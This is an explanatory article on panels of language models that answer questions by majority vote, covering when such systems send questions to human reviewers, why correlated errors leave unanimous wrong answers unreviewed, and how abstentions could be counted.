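# Abstain options in LLM voting systems: vote counting, human review and unanimous errors

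## How a panel of language models answers and when it calls a human

A language-model panel is a set of language models that answer the same question separately. A program then combines their answers, usually by majority vote. Research groups and companies use panels to label documents, screen abstracts for literature reviews and settle questions of fact, mostly where there is too much text for people to read and one model alone makes too many mistakes. Many of these systems call on a human only when the models disagree. This saves a lot of labour, but if all the models make the same mistake, they agree and no human checks the answer.

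### One question, three answers

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and once the date has passed someone has to decide whether it did. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gives the example of a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would be above $80,000 on March 24, 2025. (An oracle, in this field, is whatever mechanism decides how a contract ends.)

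A panel would handle the question roughly as follows. A search program collects documents from the web and bundles them into an evidence packet. Three models, the agents of the panel, each receive the question and the packet without seeing the others' replies. If two return YES and one returns NO, the majority answer is YES. The program can then settle the contract at YES and pay the holders, or it can escalate, which means sending the question to a person, who looks up the price. A simple rule is to choose based on the vote pattern, the count of each answer. A 3-0 vote settles the contract automatically, and a 2-1 vote, called a split vote, goes to the person.

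*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, used a two-agent version of this rule to produce its labels. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled 800 claims. If they agreed, their label was kept without human review. If they differed, a human saw both labels in shuffled order, without the models' names, and could pick either one or write in a third.

In the Bitcoin example, every agent faced a forced choice, meaning it had to return YES or NO whatever the packet contained. An abstention is a further option that lets an agent report that the evidence is insufficient to answer. If one agent abstains, the other two may still vote. Withholding means that the whole system declines to give an answer. For example, UMA, the protocol that settles contracts for the prediction market Polymarket, runs a bot that can return "Too Early" when it lacks evidence. This counts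 as withholding because it is the bot's final output. Much of the research literature calls both things abstention, so readers can easily mistake a finding about systems that withhold for one about agents that abstain.

### What a majority vote adds

A majority vote can be more accurate than the agents casting it. Suppose each of three agents is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.82 this is about 0.91, nine points higher than for a single agent. This is the three-voter case of the Condorcet Jury Theorem, and the gain depends on independence. If the three agents always failed on the same questions, the vote would be right 82% of the time, the same as each agent alone.

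Real panels fall somewhere in between. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that when models labelled content that might break a platform's rules, a majority vote of three caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms than single models did. On F1, a score that combines both kinds of mistake, the vote came within 1.8 points of a single trained human reviewer in one policy area and within 0.6 in another. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports that its models agreed strongly but were often wrong, so voting could correct few of their errors.

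### Accuracy against coverage

A system that may pass some questions to a human has two scores, coverage and accuracy, and either is misleading without the other. Coverage is the share of questions the system settles automatically. The remaining share, which goes to people, is the review load. Accuracy is measured only on the settled questions.

Research on this tradeoff is called selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the penalties for a mistake and for a rejection. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) represents a selective system as a pair (f, g), where f gives an answer to input x, and g(x) is 1 if the system releases that answer and 0 if it holds it back. Coverage is the probability that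 g(x) = 1. Selective risk is the expected loss on the inputs where g(x) = 1. If the loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, accuracy on the released answers is one minus the selective risk. For the Bitcoin panel, f is the majority vote and g is 1 when the vote is unanimous.

To see how the two scores change, suppose a panel answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The system uses some signal to rank the answers by reliability and accepts only the highest-ranked ones.

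| Settled automatically (coverage) | Wrong among those settled | Accuracy on settled questions | Sent to a human (review load) | Wrong panel answers among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 8 | 90% | 20 | 12 |
| 50 | 2 | 96% | 50 | 18 |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 80 | 20 |

The first 20 reviews are well worth doing, since 12 of them catch a wrong answer. The next 30 catch six more, and the 30 after that catch only two. In the second row, the system gets at most 92 of 100 answers right even if the human never errs, because the panel settles on a wrong answer in the other eight cases and the human never sees them.

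Real systems also accept fewer answers when they require higher accuracy. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), accepting every answer gave 81% accuracy. With a target of 95%, the best scoring method let the system accept 62.1% of answers. Of the answers left for review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. No other method tested could accept more than 22.7% at the same target. The share of answers a system can accept at a given accuracy therefore depends heavily on the method used to score them.

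Agreement within a panel is one such signal, but it is coarse. Three agents with two possible answers are either unanimous or split 2-1, so a designer who relies on agreement alone can let the panel settle either every question or only the unanimous ones. Agreement is still informative. When three open-weight models labelled 470 peer-review comments for *ReviewMap* (2026), 47 labels differed from the human reference. Of these, 30 were among the 69 comments on which the models disagreed, and the other 17 were unanimous.

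### The market study

In a Yale thesis of May 2026, Kota ran a three-agent panel on 1,189 questions that the US prediction market Kalshi had already settled. The questions come from KalshiBench, which Nel built from 1,531 Kalshi contracts after removing those with ambiguous terms (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2025). Kota kept only markets that closed on or after May 1, 2025, to lower the chance that a model had seen the outcome in training. About two thirds of the questions are on politics, sports and entertainment. The right answer was NO for 701 questions and YES for 488, so always answering NO would score 59%.

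The agents had to establish from documents what had happened. For each question, the pipeline queried the search engine Exa and took up to ten sources, none published later than one day after the market's resolution date. It then gave all three agents an identical packet listing each source's title, address and date, with extracts from its text. Kota chose this so that differences between agents would reflect how they reasoned and not what they had found. As a side effect, all three agents lack any evidence the search misses.

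According to the methods chapter, the agents were GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each returned YES or NO, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a written explanation. The prompt instructed them to decide from definitive evidence and prioritize reports of things that had already happened. It also included the instruction "If evidence is ambiguous, use your best judgment." The output format had no third value, so an agent with ten price forecasts and no actual price could report low confidence but still had to choose YES or NO. If a model failed to return a valid decision, the panel voted without it, and a tie counted as NO.

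The panel got 82.93% of the 1,189 questions right by majority vote, six more questions than DeepSeek, the best single model, which got 82.42%. If the agents' errors had been independent, the panel would have scored near 91%. Weighting each vote by the agent's confidence raised the score to 83.43%, another six questions. Kota calls the weighted vote's gain over the best single model statistically significant, but the significance tests in the thesis compare the combined systems only with one another. It is safest to treat the panel as about as accurate as its best member. A second design, in which the agents read each other's reasoning and could revise their answers, did worse, at 76.11%.

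Kota compares these numbers with the 69.3% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored in Nel's evaluation, but warns about the comparison. Nel asked the model for a forecast and gave it the question and its description, but no retrieved documents. Nel also used a different sample, 300 questions that resolved after October 1, 2025. Looking up a result is easier than predicting it, so the gap is weak evidence for panels.

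The thesis's rule is to call a human when the vote is 2-1 and to allow automatic settlement when it is 3-0. The agents were unanimous on 978 of the 1,189 questions and split on 211, so the rule would settle 82.3% of the questions automatically (its coverage) and send 17.7% to a human (its review load). Accuracy on the settled questions was 88.34%. A stricter version also requires high average confidence and settles fewer questions. No human reviewed any answers in the study. Kota computed these figures afterwards, on the same questions that had suggested the rule, so a new set of questions could well give somewhat different results.

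### How far to trust the numbers

This is a single-author thesis, and its models were small or already old when it came out. In December 2025, Nel tested frontier models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both newer than their counterparts on Kota's panel. Newer agents would probably make fewer mistakes on the same packets, but the study cannot establish whether their remaining mistakes would fall on the same questions.

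The effective sample is also smaller than 1,189 rows, because the panel's errors on rows from the same market tend to occur together. The rows come from 703 distinct markets, 486 of which appear twice. For example, a market on which company will go public can yield one row for Stripe and another for Klarna. The panel got both rows right in 380 of the 486 pairs, one right in 67, and neither in 39. If errors had been independent at the same overall rate, it would have gotten both rows wrong in about 11 pairs. With one row per market, accuracy is 81.9% (95% confidence interval 78.9% to 84.6%).

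One of the agents is listed as GPT-5 nano in the abstract and methods, but as GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in the tables of accuracy and shared errors. This doesn't affect the counts of unanimous and split votes, but it is unclear which model cast a third of the votes.

This study counts an answer as right if it matches Kalshi's ruling. According to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*, which draws on Bloomberg, one Kalshi employee enters an outcome, a second decides independently, and an AI agent checks both against its own suggestion. Complex cases get extra review. The process is careful, but its results can depend on a contract's exact wording. For example, Kalshi settled a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" as NO after the executive said "Warner Brothers". An agent in the study could read the evidence well and still be marked wrong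 on a question like that.

The rule also has a structural problem, separate from these limits. Suppose the packet for the Bitcoin question holds ten forecasts and no price for March 24. Three agents under forced choice may all return NO because they found no report to the contrary, and the program will settle the question on that 3-0 vote just as it would if all three had read the price off a chart. Kota proposes giving each agent a third output, "insufficient evidence", but does not test it. How would that output change the way a program counts votes, and how many of the panel's shared mistakes would then reach a person?

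## Why unanimous wrong answers pass the review rule

More than half of the panel's wrong answers in the market study came from unanimous votes, which the review rule accepts without human review. Kota reports that the panel was right on 88.34% of the 978 unanimous questions and 57.82% of the 211 split ones. That makes 203 errors, of which 114 (56%) were unanimous and 89 were split votes in which the majority was wrong.

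The 56% figure is rough, because sampling error alone gives a range of about 49% to 63%, and the repeated markets widen it. The error rate on unanimous answers also differed a lot between the thesis's two designs. In the deliberation design, the agents agreed on 1,002 questions in their first round, before they read each other's reasoning. The system's final answers to those questions were right only 80.24% of the time, so about 198 were wrong. Kota describes this first round as identical to the independent design, and the thesis does not explain the eight-point gap.

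Agreement is also a weaker sign that an answer is correct on some topics than on others. Of the 50 questions about companies, the panel split on only 10 but got 21 wrong. Even if the majority was wrong in all 10 splits, at least 11 of the 40 unanimous answers were wrong. The same calculation for cryptocurrency gives at least 11 errors among 48 unanimous answers.

### What independent errors would look like

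If the agents' errors were independent, the review rule would catch nearly all of them. With p again as each agent's accuracy and q = 1 − p as its error rate, all three are wrong with probability q³, so a 3-0 vote on a YES/NO question is right with probability

p³ / (p³ + q³) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)³).

For p = 0.82 this is about 0.99. A 2-1 vote would be right with probability p²q / (p²q + pq²), which simplifies to p. Two opposing votes cancel and leave the evidence of a single agent. Split votes should therefore have been right about 82% of the time, but in the market study they were right 58% of the time.

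The table below shows how many questions would fall into each vote pattern if the three agents' errors were independent, given their actual accuracies (82.34%, 82.42% and 81.24%). The expected counts are rounded.

| Vote | Expected with independent errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-0, right | 656 | 864 |
| 2-1, majority right | 432 | 122 |
| 2-1, majority wrong | 95 | 89 |
| 3-0, wrong | 7 | 114 |

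With independent errors, the panel would have made about 102 mistakes, and the rule would have sent 95 of them to a person. Reviewers would also have had more work, since about 527 questions would have split instead of 211. Shared errors therefore make the rule's review workload look smaller than it should be, because the agents agree on many questions where a better mix of agents would have disagreed.

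The biggest difference is in the second row. A majority vote can correct an agent only when it errs alone, which happened 122 times in the real data instead of 432. Each agent makes the same number of mistakes in both columns, but in the real data far more of them fall on the same questions.

### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

Kota measures this overlap with the Pearson correlation. For each agent, write down a 1 for every question it got wrong and a 0 for every question it got right. If two agents have error rates q₁ and q₂, and both are wrong on a share q₁₂ of the questions, the correlation between their lists is

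r = (q₁₂ − q₁q₂) / √(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

The correlation r between two agents' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents fail on exactly the same questions. DeepSeek and Llama had error rates of 17.6% and 18.8%. Independent agents with those rates would both be wrong on 3.3% of questions. DeepSeek and Llama were both wrong on 13.5%, which gives r = 0.689. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77.0% of the time.

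The OpenAI model's errors overlapped less with those of the other two models, at 0.580 with DeepSeek and 0.529 with Llama. Kota's figures imply that DeepSeek and Llama were both wrong on 161 questions. The OpenAI model was right on 47 of those, so the review rule would send them to a person. They make up more than half of the 89 wrong majorities that the rule would catch. On the remaining 114 questions, the OpenAI model made the same mistake as the other two.

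A correlation is hard to interpret directly, so researchers often convert it into an effective number of votes. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers and a thousand interviews can carry the information of a few hundred. Suppose k measurements are equally noisy and have an average pairwise correlation of r. The variance of their mean is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times the variance of one measurement. For n independent measurements it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives

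n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The mean correlation in the market study was about 0.60, so its three agents were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4 independent votes.

This summary number can't replace a count of unanimous errors, because pairwise correlations describe how often two agents fail together, not how often all three do. With the same accuracies and pairwise overlaps, the market study could have had anywhere from 89 to 133 unanimous errors. Anyone running a panel who has a set of questions with known answers should count the unanimous errors directly.

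### Shared errors in other panels

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and chose whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The pairs came from a dataset in which 100 people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a model's answer as wrong if it differed from the people's most common label.

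The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When Kohli simulated models with the same individual error patterns but independent errors, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The simulation accounted for differences in difficulty between pairs, which explained only 6.8% of the gap.

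All nine models agreed on 319 pairs. They were right on 290 of these (90.9%) and wrong on 29, while independent voters would have been right on more than 99.9%. Kohli counts 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, including these 29. On the other 22, the models split between two wrong labels, which was possible because the task had three labels. If the right label is "neither", for example, some models can answer "entails" while others answer "contradicts", and a review rule would flag the split vote. A YES/NO question has only one wrong answer, so if every agent is wrong, they all agree.

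Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 pairs, 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and on average about 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label.

Kohli tried several remedies, and none restored independence. Rewording the prompt or raising the sampling temperature changed almost nothing. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the effective number to 1.94, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered it to 1.93. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found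 somewhat more independence in a panel of ten open-weight judges, which were worth 3.51 votes. It points out that the discount applies to right votes as well, so even a 10-0 result provides only as much evidence as about three and a half independent judges.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, covered far more models but used a different measure. They calculated how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. Among 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks among the wrong options. Among 71 models on another set of 14,042 questions, it was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks. Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since test writers try to make some wrong options tempting. The cause hardly matters for a review rule, because the agents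 agree either way.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after accounting for models from the same company or with the same architecture. So more accurate agents would make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes could be unanimous.

A test with newer models shows that shared errors do not always produce a unanimous vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But there were only five questions that every model got wrong, and one of those was about a government resolution whose text was not in the prompt. The majority was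 wrong on about 48 questions, so at least 43 of those errors would have been split votes.

This happened because the models varied in ability, from 58% to 91% accuracy. The weaker ones chose the same wrong option, while a few stronger ones did not. But a rule that settles only unanimous answers would have sent about two thirds of the test to a human, because all 15 models were right together on only 95 questions. Kohli's panel has the same pattern. Only 29 of its 280 wrong majorities were unanimous, but 681 of its 1,000 pairs would have gone to review, and 9% of the answers the rule settled would still have been wrong.

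Forecasting gives the highest correlation, though the result needs careful reading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

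The 0.77 can't be compared with the market study's 0.60, because Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. On that measure, forecasters who all answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they faced the same outcomes. The models also had no search results to read. Spiro's study is good evidence that three companies' models lean the same way on the same questions, but it does not show how often a panel that reads documents will agree on a wrong answer.

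Smaller studies in other fields found similar results. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled the causes of students' mistakes in maths tutoring sessions. The models agreed more with one another than with the human reference labels, and their consensus was no better than the best single model. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that 13.4% of unanimous answers to a set of medical exam questions were wrong.

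The main evidence on the other side comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), in which models checked whether a research report or a coding transcript met a stated requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the transcripts. If overlap means the errors two models share divided by all the errors either made, the corresponding figures for pairs in the market study are 44% to 59%.

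Peng and colleagues found that the three models differed in strictness. On the coding transcripts, for example, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Strong models can therefore err in different places. But this benchmark excluded any requirement that annotators could not judge from the material provided, so its models always had the evidence they needed, whereas agents on a market panel often lack it.

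### Why stricter voting leaves these errors in place

The usual way to make a voting system more careful is to require more agreement before it accepts an answer, but a three-agent panel that already requires three votes can't require more. The 864 right unanimous answers and the 114 wrong ones all have three votes, so no threshold on the vote count can separate them. Weighting the votes can't change these answers either, because if all three agents return NO, any set of positive weights also gives NO.

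Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, explain when a stricter threshold does help. They describe each question by two numbers. Deceptiveness, δ, measures how strongly the question pulls an agent towards one particular wrong answer that looks right. Bewilderment, η, is the probability that the agent gives some other wrong answer, as it might when guessing how many jelly beans are in a jar. An agent's possible answers then have these probabilities:

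- right answer: (1 − η)(1 − δ)
- the specious answer: (1 − η)δ
- some other wrong answer: η

A unanimity rule protects against wrong answers on bewildering questions but not on deceptive ones, even when both are equally hard. For example, each agent might be right only 10% of the time on either question. If the question is purely deceptive (δ = 0.9, η = 0), three agents all give the specious answer with probability 0.9³, or 73%. When the agents agree, the system accepts their answer without human review, and that answer is almost always wrong. If the question is purely bewildering (δ = 0, η = 0.9), the wrong guesses scatter, so the agents rarely agree and the question usually goes to a human.

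The formulas also show what happens as a panel grows. With k agents that answer independently once the question is fixed, the chance of a unanimous right answer is (1 − η)ᵏ(1 − δ)ᵏ and the chance of a unanimous specious answer is (1 − η)ᵏδᵏ. If wrong guesses never coincide, a unanimous answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))ᵏ).

Bewilderment cancels out, so it affects how often the panel agrees but not how trustworthy a unanimous answer is. Each extra agent makes a unanimous answer more trustworthy if δ is below 0.5 and less trustworthy if δ is above 0.5. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove a matching result for panels that accept the most common answer. As the panel grows very large, its accuracy on a question approaches 100% if δ is below 0.5 and zero if δ is above 0.5.

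This method works poorly on YES/NO questions because they have only one wrong answer, so wrong guesses always agree. An agent that doesn't know the answer is close to flipping a coin, and three coin flips all land on the wrong answer one time in eight. Agents that don't know but are forced to choose will therefore sometimes be unanimously wrong, even if nothing in the evidence is misleading.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to 50 copies of Llama3-70B-instruct, which had to answer without showing any working. The system withheld its answer when no answer reached the voting threshold. As the threshold rose, accuracy on the questions it answered went from 61% to 88% for multiplication and from 48% to 65% for expressions with several operations. This large gain came entirely from withholding, because a higher threshold can never increase the number of right answers. Even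 after the gain, 12% of the answers it gave to multiplication problems and 35% of those it gave to expressions with several operations were wrong.

Those panels consisted of copies of one model, so a question that misled one copy was likely to mislead the rest. Whether a question misleads depends on the model as well as the question, and a panel of different models does better on questions that mislead only some of them. The market study used models from three companies to make such questions more common, but its correlations suggest that they were less common than intended.

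The vote counts don't show whether a larger panel would have exposed the 114 errors. Consider two hypothetical sets of 1,189 questions, and suppose that on any given question all agents are equally accurate and answer independently. In the "often misleading" set, each agent is wrong 80% of the time on 222 questions and 4% of the time on the other 967. In the "always misleading" set, each agent is always wrong on 85 questions, wrong half the time on 236, and wrong about 1% of the time on the other 868. With three agents, both sets would be expected to produce the vote counts that Kota observed. With nine agents, the expected number of unanimous errors would be about 30 in the first set and 85 in the second.

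| Question set | Agents | Unanimous errors | Sent to a human | Accuracy on settled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either set | 3 | 114 | 211 | 88% |
| Often misleading | 9 | 30 | 474 | 96% |
| Always misleading | 9 | 85 | 333 | 90% |

In the often misleading set, six more agents expose most of the hidden errors but more than double the number of reviews. In the always misleading set, most of the errors stay unanimous however many agents join. The real questions may resemble either set or a mixture. Agents that all read the same incomplete packet are probably closer to the always misleading case, since another agent can't find a document that the search missed. The majority vote does not become more accurate with nine agents in either set, staying at about 82% or 83%.

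The effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), has a similar ceiling, approaching 1/r as k grows. The limit is about 2.6 votes for Kohli's models, and a panel of five already reaches 1.96. For agents as correlated as those in the market study, the limit is about 1.7, so no number of them would be worth two independent voters. More sophisticated ways of combining votes helped Kohli's panel little, with the best stable method closing at most 11% of the gap to independent voting on any of four datasets. Repeated votes from the same model stop helping even sooner. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain came within three to five votes, because repetition averages out random errors but not the mistakes a model makes every time.

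*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines the "shared-error floor" as the probability that every model agrees on one wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect these errors. The market study's panel agreed on a wrong answer for 114 of 1,189 questions, a floor of 9.6%. To find those errors without replacing the agents or their evidence, the program needs information from each agent besides its YES or NO.

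## How abstentions are counted

An abstain option gives each agent a third possible output, so the program needs a rule for counting abstentions. The same set of outputs can settle a question under one rule and send it to a person under another.

### Ten vote patterns and four rules

Three agents that can each return YES, NO or an abstention can produce 27 combinations. If it doesn't matter which agent gave which output, these reduce to ten vote patterns. Four contain no abstentions and also occur under forced choice. Five are mixed patterns, with at least one answer and at least one abstention. In the tenth, all three agents abstain.

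A program could apply any of these rules:

- Majority of votes cast: ignore the abstentions and settle on the answer with more votes.
- Majority of the whole panel: settle on an answer only if more than half of all the agents chose it, which means two out of three.
- Majority with a minimum number of votes: ignore the abstentions, but settle only if enough agents voted. The table uses a minimum of three. With a minimum of two, a three-agent panel would get the same results as under a majority of the whole panel.
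- Three equal votes: settle only if all three agents gave the same answer.

| YES | NO | Abstain | Majority of votes cast | Majority of whole panel | Majority, at least three votes | Three equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | YES | YES | YES | YES |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | YES | YES | YES | human |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | YES | YES | human | human |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | YES | human | human | human |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | human | human | human | human |
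| 0 | 0 | 3 | human | human | human | human |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | NO | human | human | human |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | NO | NO | human | human |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | NO | NO | NO | human |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | NO | NO | NO | NO |

If an answer needs a majority of the votes cast, an agent that abstains leaves the decision to the others, even if only one other agent votes. If it needs a majority of the whole panel, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against the leading answer. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the second rule, with three branches that have three votes each and a threshold of five of the nine votes. One type of branch never votes for the most common label, so its abstention counts as three votes against that label, which then needs five of the six votes from the other two branches.

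Requiring a minimum number of votes can have the odd effect of letting YES win because an agent voted NO. With a minimum of three, two YES votes and an abstention go to a human. If the third agent votes NO instead of abstaining, the minimum is met and the program settles the question as YES. In larger panels, this rule can also let a small group decide. With nine agents and a minimum of five votes, three YES votes beat two NO votes even though four agents abstained.

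If the program requires three matching votes, any agent can block settlement by abstaining. *EARS* (2026) uses a unanimity rule to build training data about when an AI agent should decline a request. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each label an example, and the label counts only if all three choose the same category. The study can use such a strict rule because it can leave disputed examples out of the training set. A prediction market has to settle every contract, so a person has to handle each blocked question.

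The best rule varies by panel, because the right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) criticizes bare "three votes wins" rules for setting a threshold without measuring its consequences. It recommends validating the abstention rule and separately checking whether the chosen answer is correct.

### Kota's proposal and the treatment of failed agents

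Kota specifies an outcome for only one of the mixed patterns. If one agent votes YES and two abstain, the system should escalate the question, because a single vote should not count as a resolution. This rules out deciding by a majority of votes cast, since the single YES would win. Kota also expects mixed patterns to trigger human review, which suggests that all three votes must match for the system to accept an answer. The thesis does not mention three abstentions, which a program could count as a unanimous answer if it checked only whether the outputs matched.

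The hardest pattern to decide on is two matching votes and one abstention. A lenient rule might accept the shared answer without human review, since no agent disagrees. But abstentions could then hide disagreements that a forced choice would have revealed. If two agents vote YES and the third abstains, the third might have voted NO if forced to choose, and a person would have reviewed the 2-1 split.

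If the outvoted agent had abstained in each of the market study's 211 split votes, the lenient rule would have settled all of those questions automatically. Accuracy on settled questions would have fallen from 88% to 83%, which is no better than settling everything by majority vote. If the program instead requires three equal votes, every question that would have split still goes to a person, as long as agents that don't abstain vote as they would have under forced choice.

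The market study's program drops failed agents and counts a tie as NO. This procedure would handle abstentions badly. Kota designed it for failures such as a provider's server error, and the program tries each agent up to three times before dropping it. With three agents, a tie can occur only when one fails.

If a programmer reused this procedure for abstentions, one YES and two abstentions would leave a single valid vote, and the program would return YES. One YES, one NO and one abstention would leave a tie, and the program would return NO, even though only one agent chose that answer. The thesis also states that a YES outcome needs at least two YES votes. Under that rule, one YES and two abstentions would produce a NO instead. The question would not reach a person under either reading.

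It is reasonable to drop an agent that failed because of a server error, since the error usually has nothing to do with the question. An abstention is different because the agent has read the packet and judged it inadequate.

### What an abstention reveals about the answer

A statistician would ask how likely each agent's output is if the right answer is YES, and how likely it is if the right answer is NO. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the three outputs. If the agents' outputs are independent once the right answer is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

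P(YES | x₁, x₂, x₃) / P(NO | x₁, x₂, x₃) = [P(YES) / P(NO)] × [P(x₁ | YES) / P(x₁ | NO)] × [P(x₂ | YES) / P(x₂ | NO)] × [P(x₃ | YES) / P(x₃ | NO)].

The first ratio on the right is the odds of YES before anyone votes. Each of the other ratios, called likelihood ratios, shows how much one agent's output changes those odds. Suppose an agent abstains with probability a whichever answer is right, and its vote is correct with probability p when it does vote. Its likelihood ratios are then:

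- for a YES vote: (1 − a)p / ((1 − a)(1 − p)) = p / (1 − p)
- for a NO vote: (1 − a)(1 − p) / ((1 − a)p) = (1 − p) / p
- for an abstention: a / a = 1

An abstention multiplies the odds by 1, so it favours neither answer. For p = 0.82, a YES vote multiplies the odds by about 4.6. If the odds start out even, one YES and two abstentions give YES an 82% chance of being right, the same as a 2-1 vote for YES. A system that sends 2-1 votes to a person should therefore do the same with one YES and two abstentions, as Kota proposes. Two YES votes and an abstention give 95%, though this figure is too high if the agents make the same mistakes.

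An abstention can be evidence for one answer if agents abstain more often when that answer is right. This could easily happen with a prediction market question such as whether a company went public last month. If it did, a search will probably find articles about it, but if it didn't, there may be no article that confirms this. An agent that finds nothing might then abstain, so abstentions would be more common when the right answer is NO.

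Suppose agents abstain on 30% of questions when the right answer is NO and on 10% when it is YES. Each abstention then multiplies the odds of YES by 0.1/0.3, or one third. With p at 0.82 and even starting odds, one YES vote and two abstentions give YES a 39% chance of being right. A majority of votes cast would choose YES, although NO is more likely.

Even an abstention that favours neither answer can make the other votes less trustworthy, because agents may abstain more often on hard questions. To include this, let d stand for the difficulty of the question, and assume that outputs are independent once both the right answer and the difficulty are fixed. The probability of the three outputs if the right answer is YES is then

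P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | YES) = Σ P(d) × P(x₁ | YES, d) × P(x₂ | YES, d) × P(x₃ | YES, d),

where the sum runs over the levels of difficulty. The formula for NO has the same form.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard. On easy questions, each agent abstains 2% of the time and its votes are right 95% of the time. On hard questions, it abstains half the time and its votes are right only 60% of the time. These rates are the same for YES and NO questions, which are equally common. The table shows the chance that YES is right, calculated with and without the abstentions.

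| Outputs | Chance of YES if abstentions are dropped | Chance of YES if abstentions are counted |
|---|---|---|
| Three YES | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Two YES, one abstention | 98.6% | 85.0% |
| One YES, two abstentions | 91.0% | 60.4% |

Given only the two YES votes, there is a 4% chance that the question is hard. The abstention raises that chance to 48%. A program that drops the abstention would treat the answer as almost certain, but that answer would be wrong about one time in seven. If agents abstained equally often on easy and hard questions, the two columns would be the same.

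### Data programming, an older way to combine votes and abstentions

In data programming, experts label large amounts of data by writing short programs, called labelling functions, that can vote on an item's label or abstain. For example, a function might label an email as spam if it contains a certain phrase and abstain otherwise. Ratner and colleagues introduced the method in *Data Programming* (2016) because many applications have no large hand-labelled training set, and hiring experts to label each item is expensive.

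In *The Word is Mightier than the Label* (2021), a labelling function gives each item a label of −1 or 1, or a 0 if it abstains. A statistical model combines the outputs of all the functions to estimate each item's probability of belonging to one of the two classes. Researchers then train a classifier on these probabilities, giving more weight to items whose labels are more certain.

A simple version of the statistical model describes each labelling function by two numbers. One is β, the probability that it votes, and the other is α, the probability that its vote is right. Its possible outputs then have these probabilities:

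- the right label: βα
- the wrong label: β(1 − α)
- an abstention: 1 − β

This matches the calculation for a language model with a = 1 − β and p = α, so an abstention again favours neither label. That assumption is reasonable for a keyword rule, which abstains whenever its phrase is missing, but less safe for a language model that abstains because a question seems hard.

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) uses labelling functions to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Some of these functions abstain when the responses differ by too little or too much on some measure, which lowers the number of votes but may make the remaining ones more accurate. A function's accuracy can also vary a lot between datasets. A rule based on text length was right almost 70% of the time on one dataset and about 52% on another.

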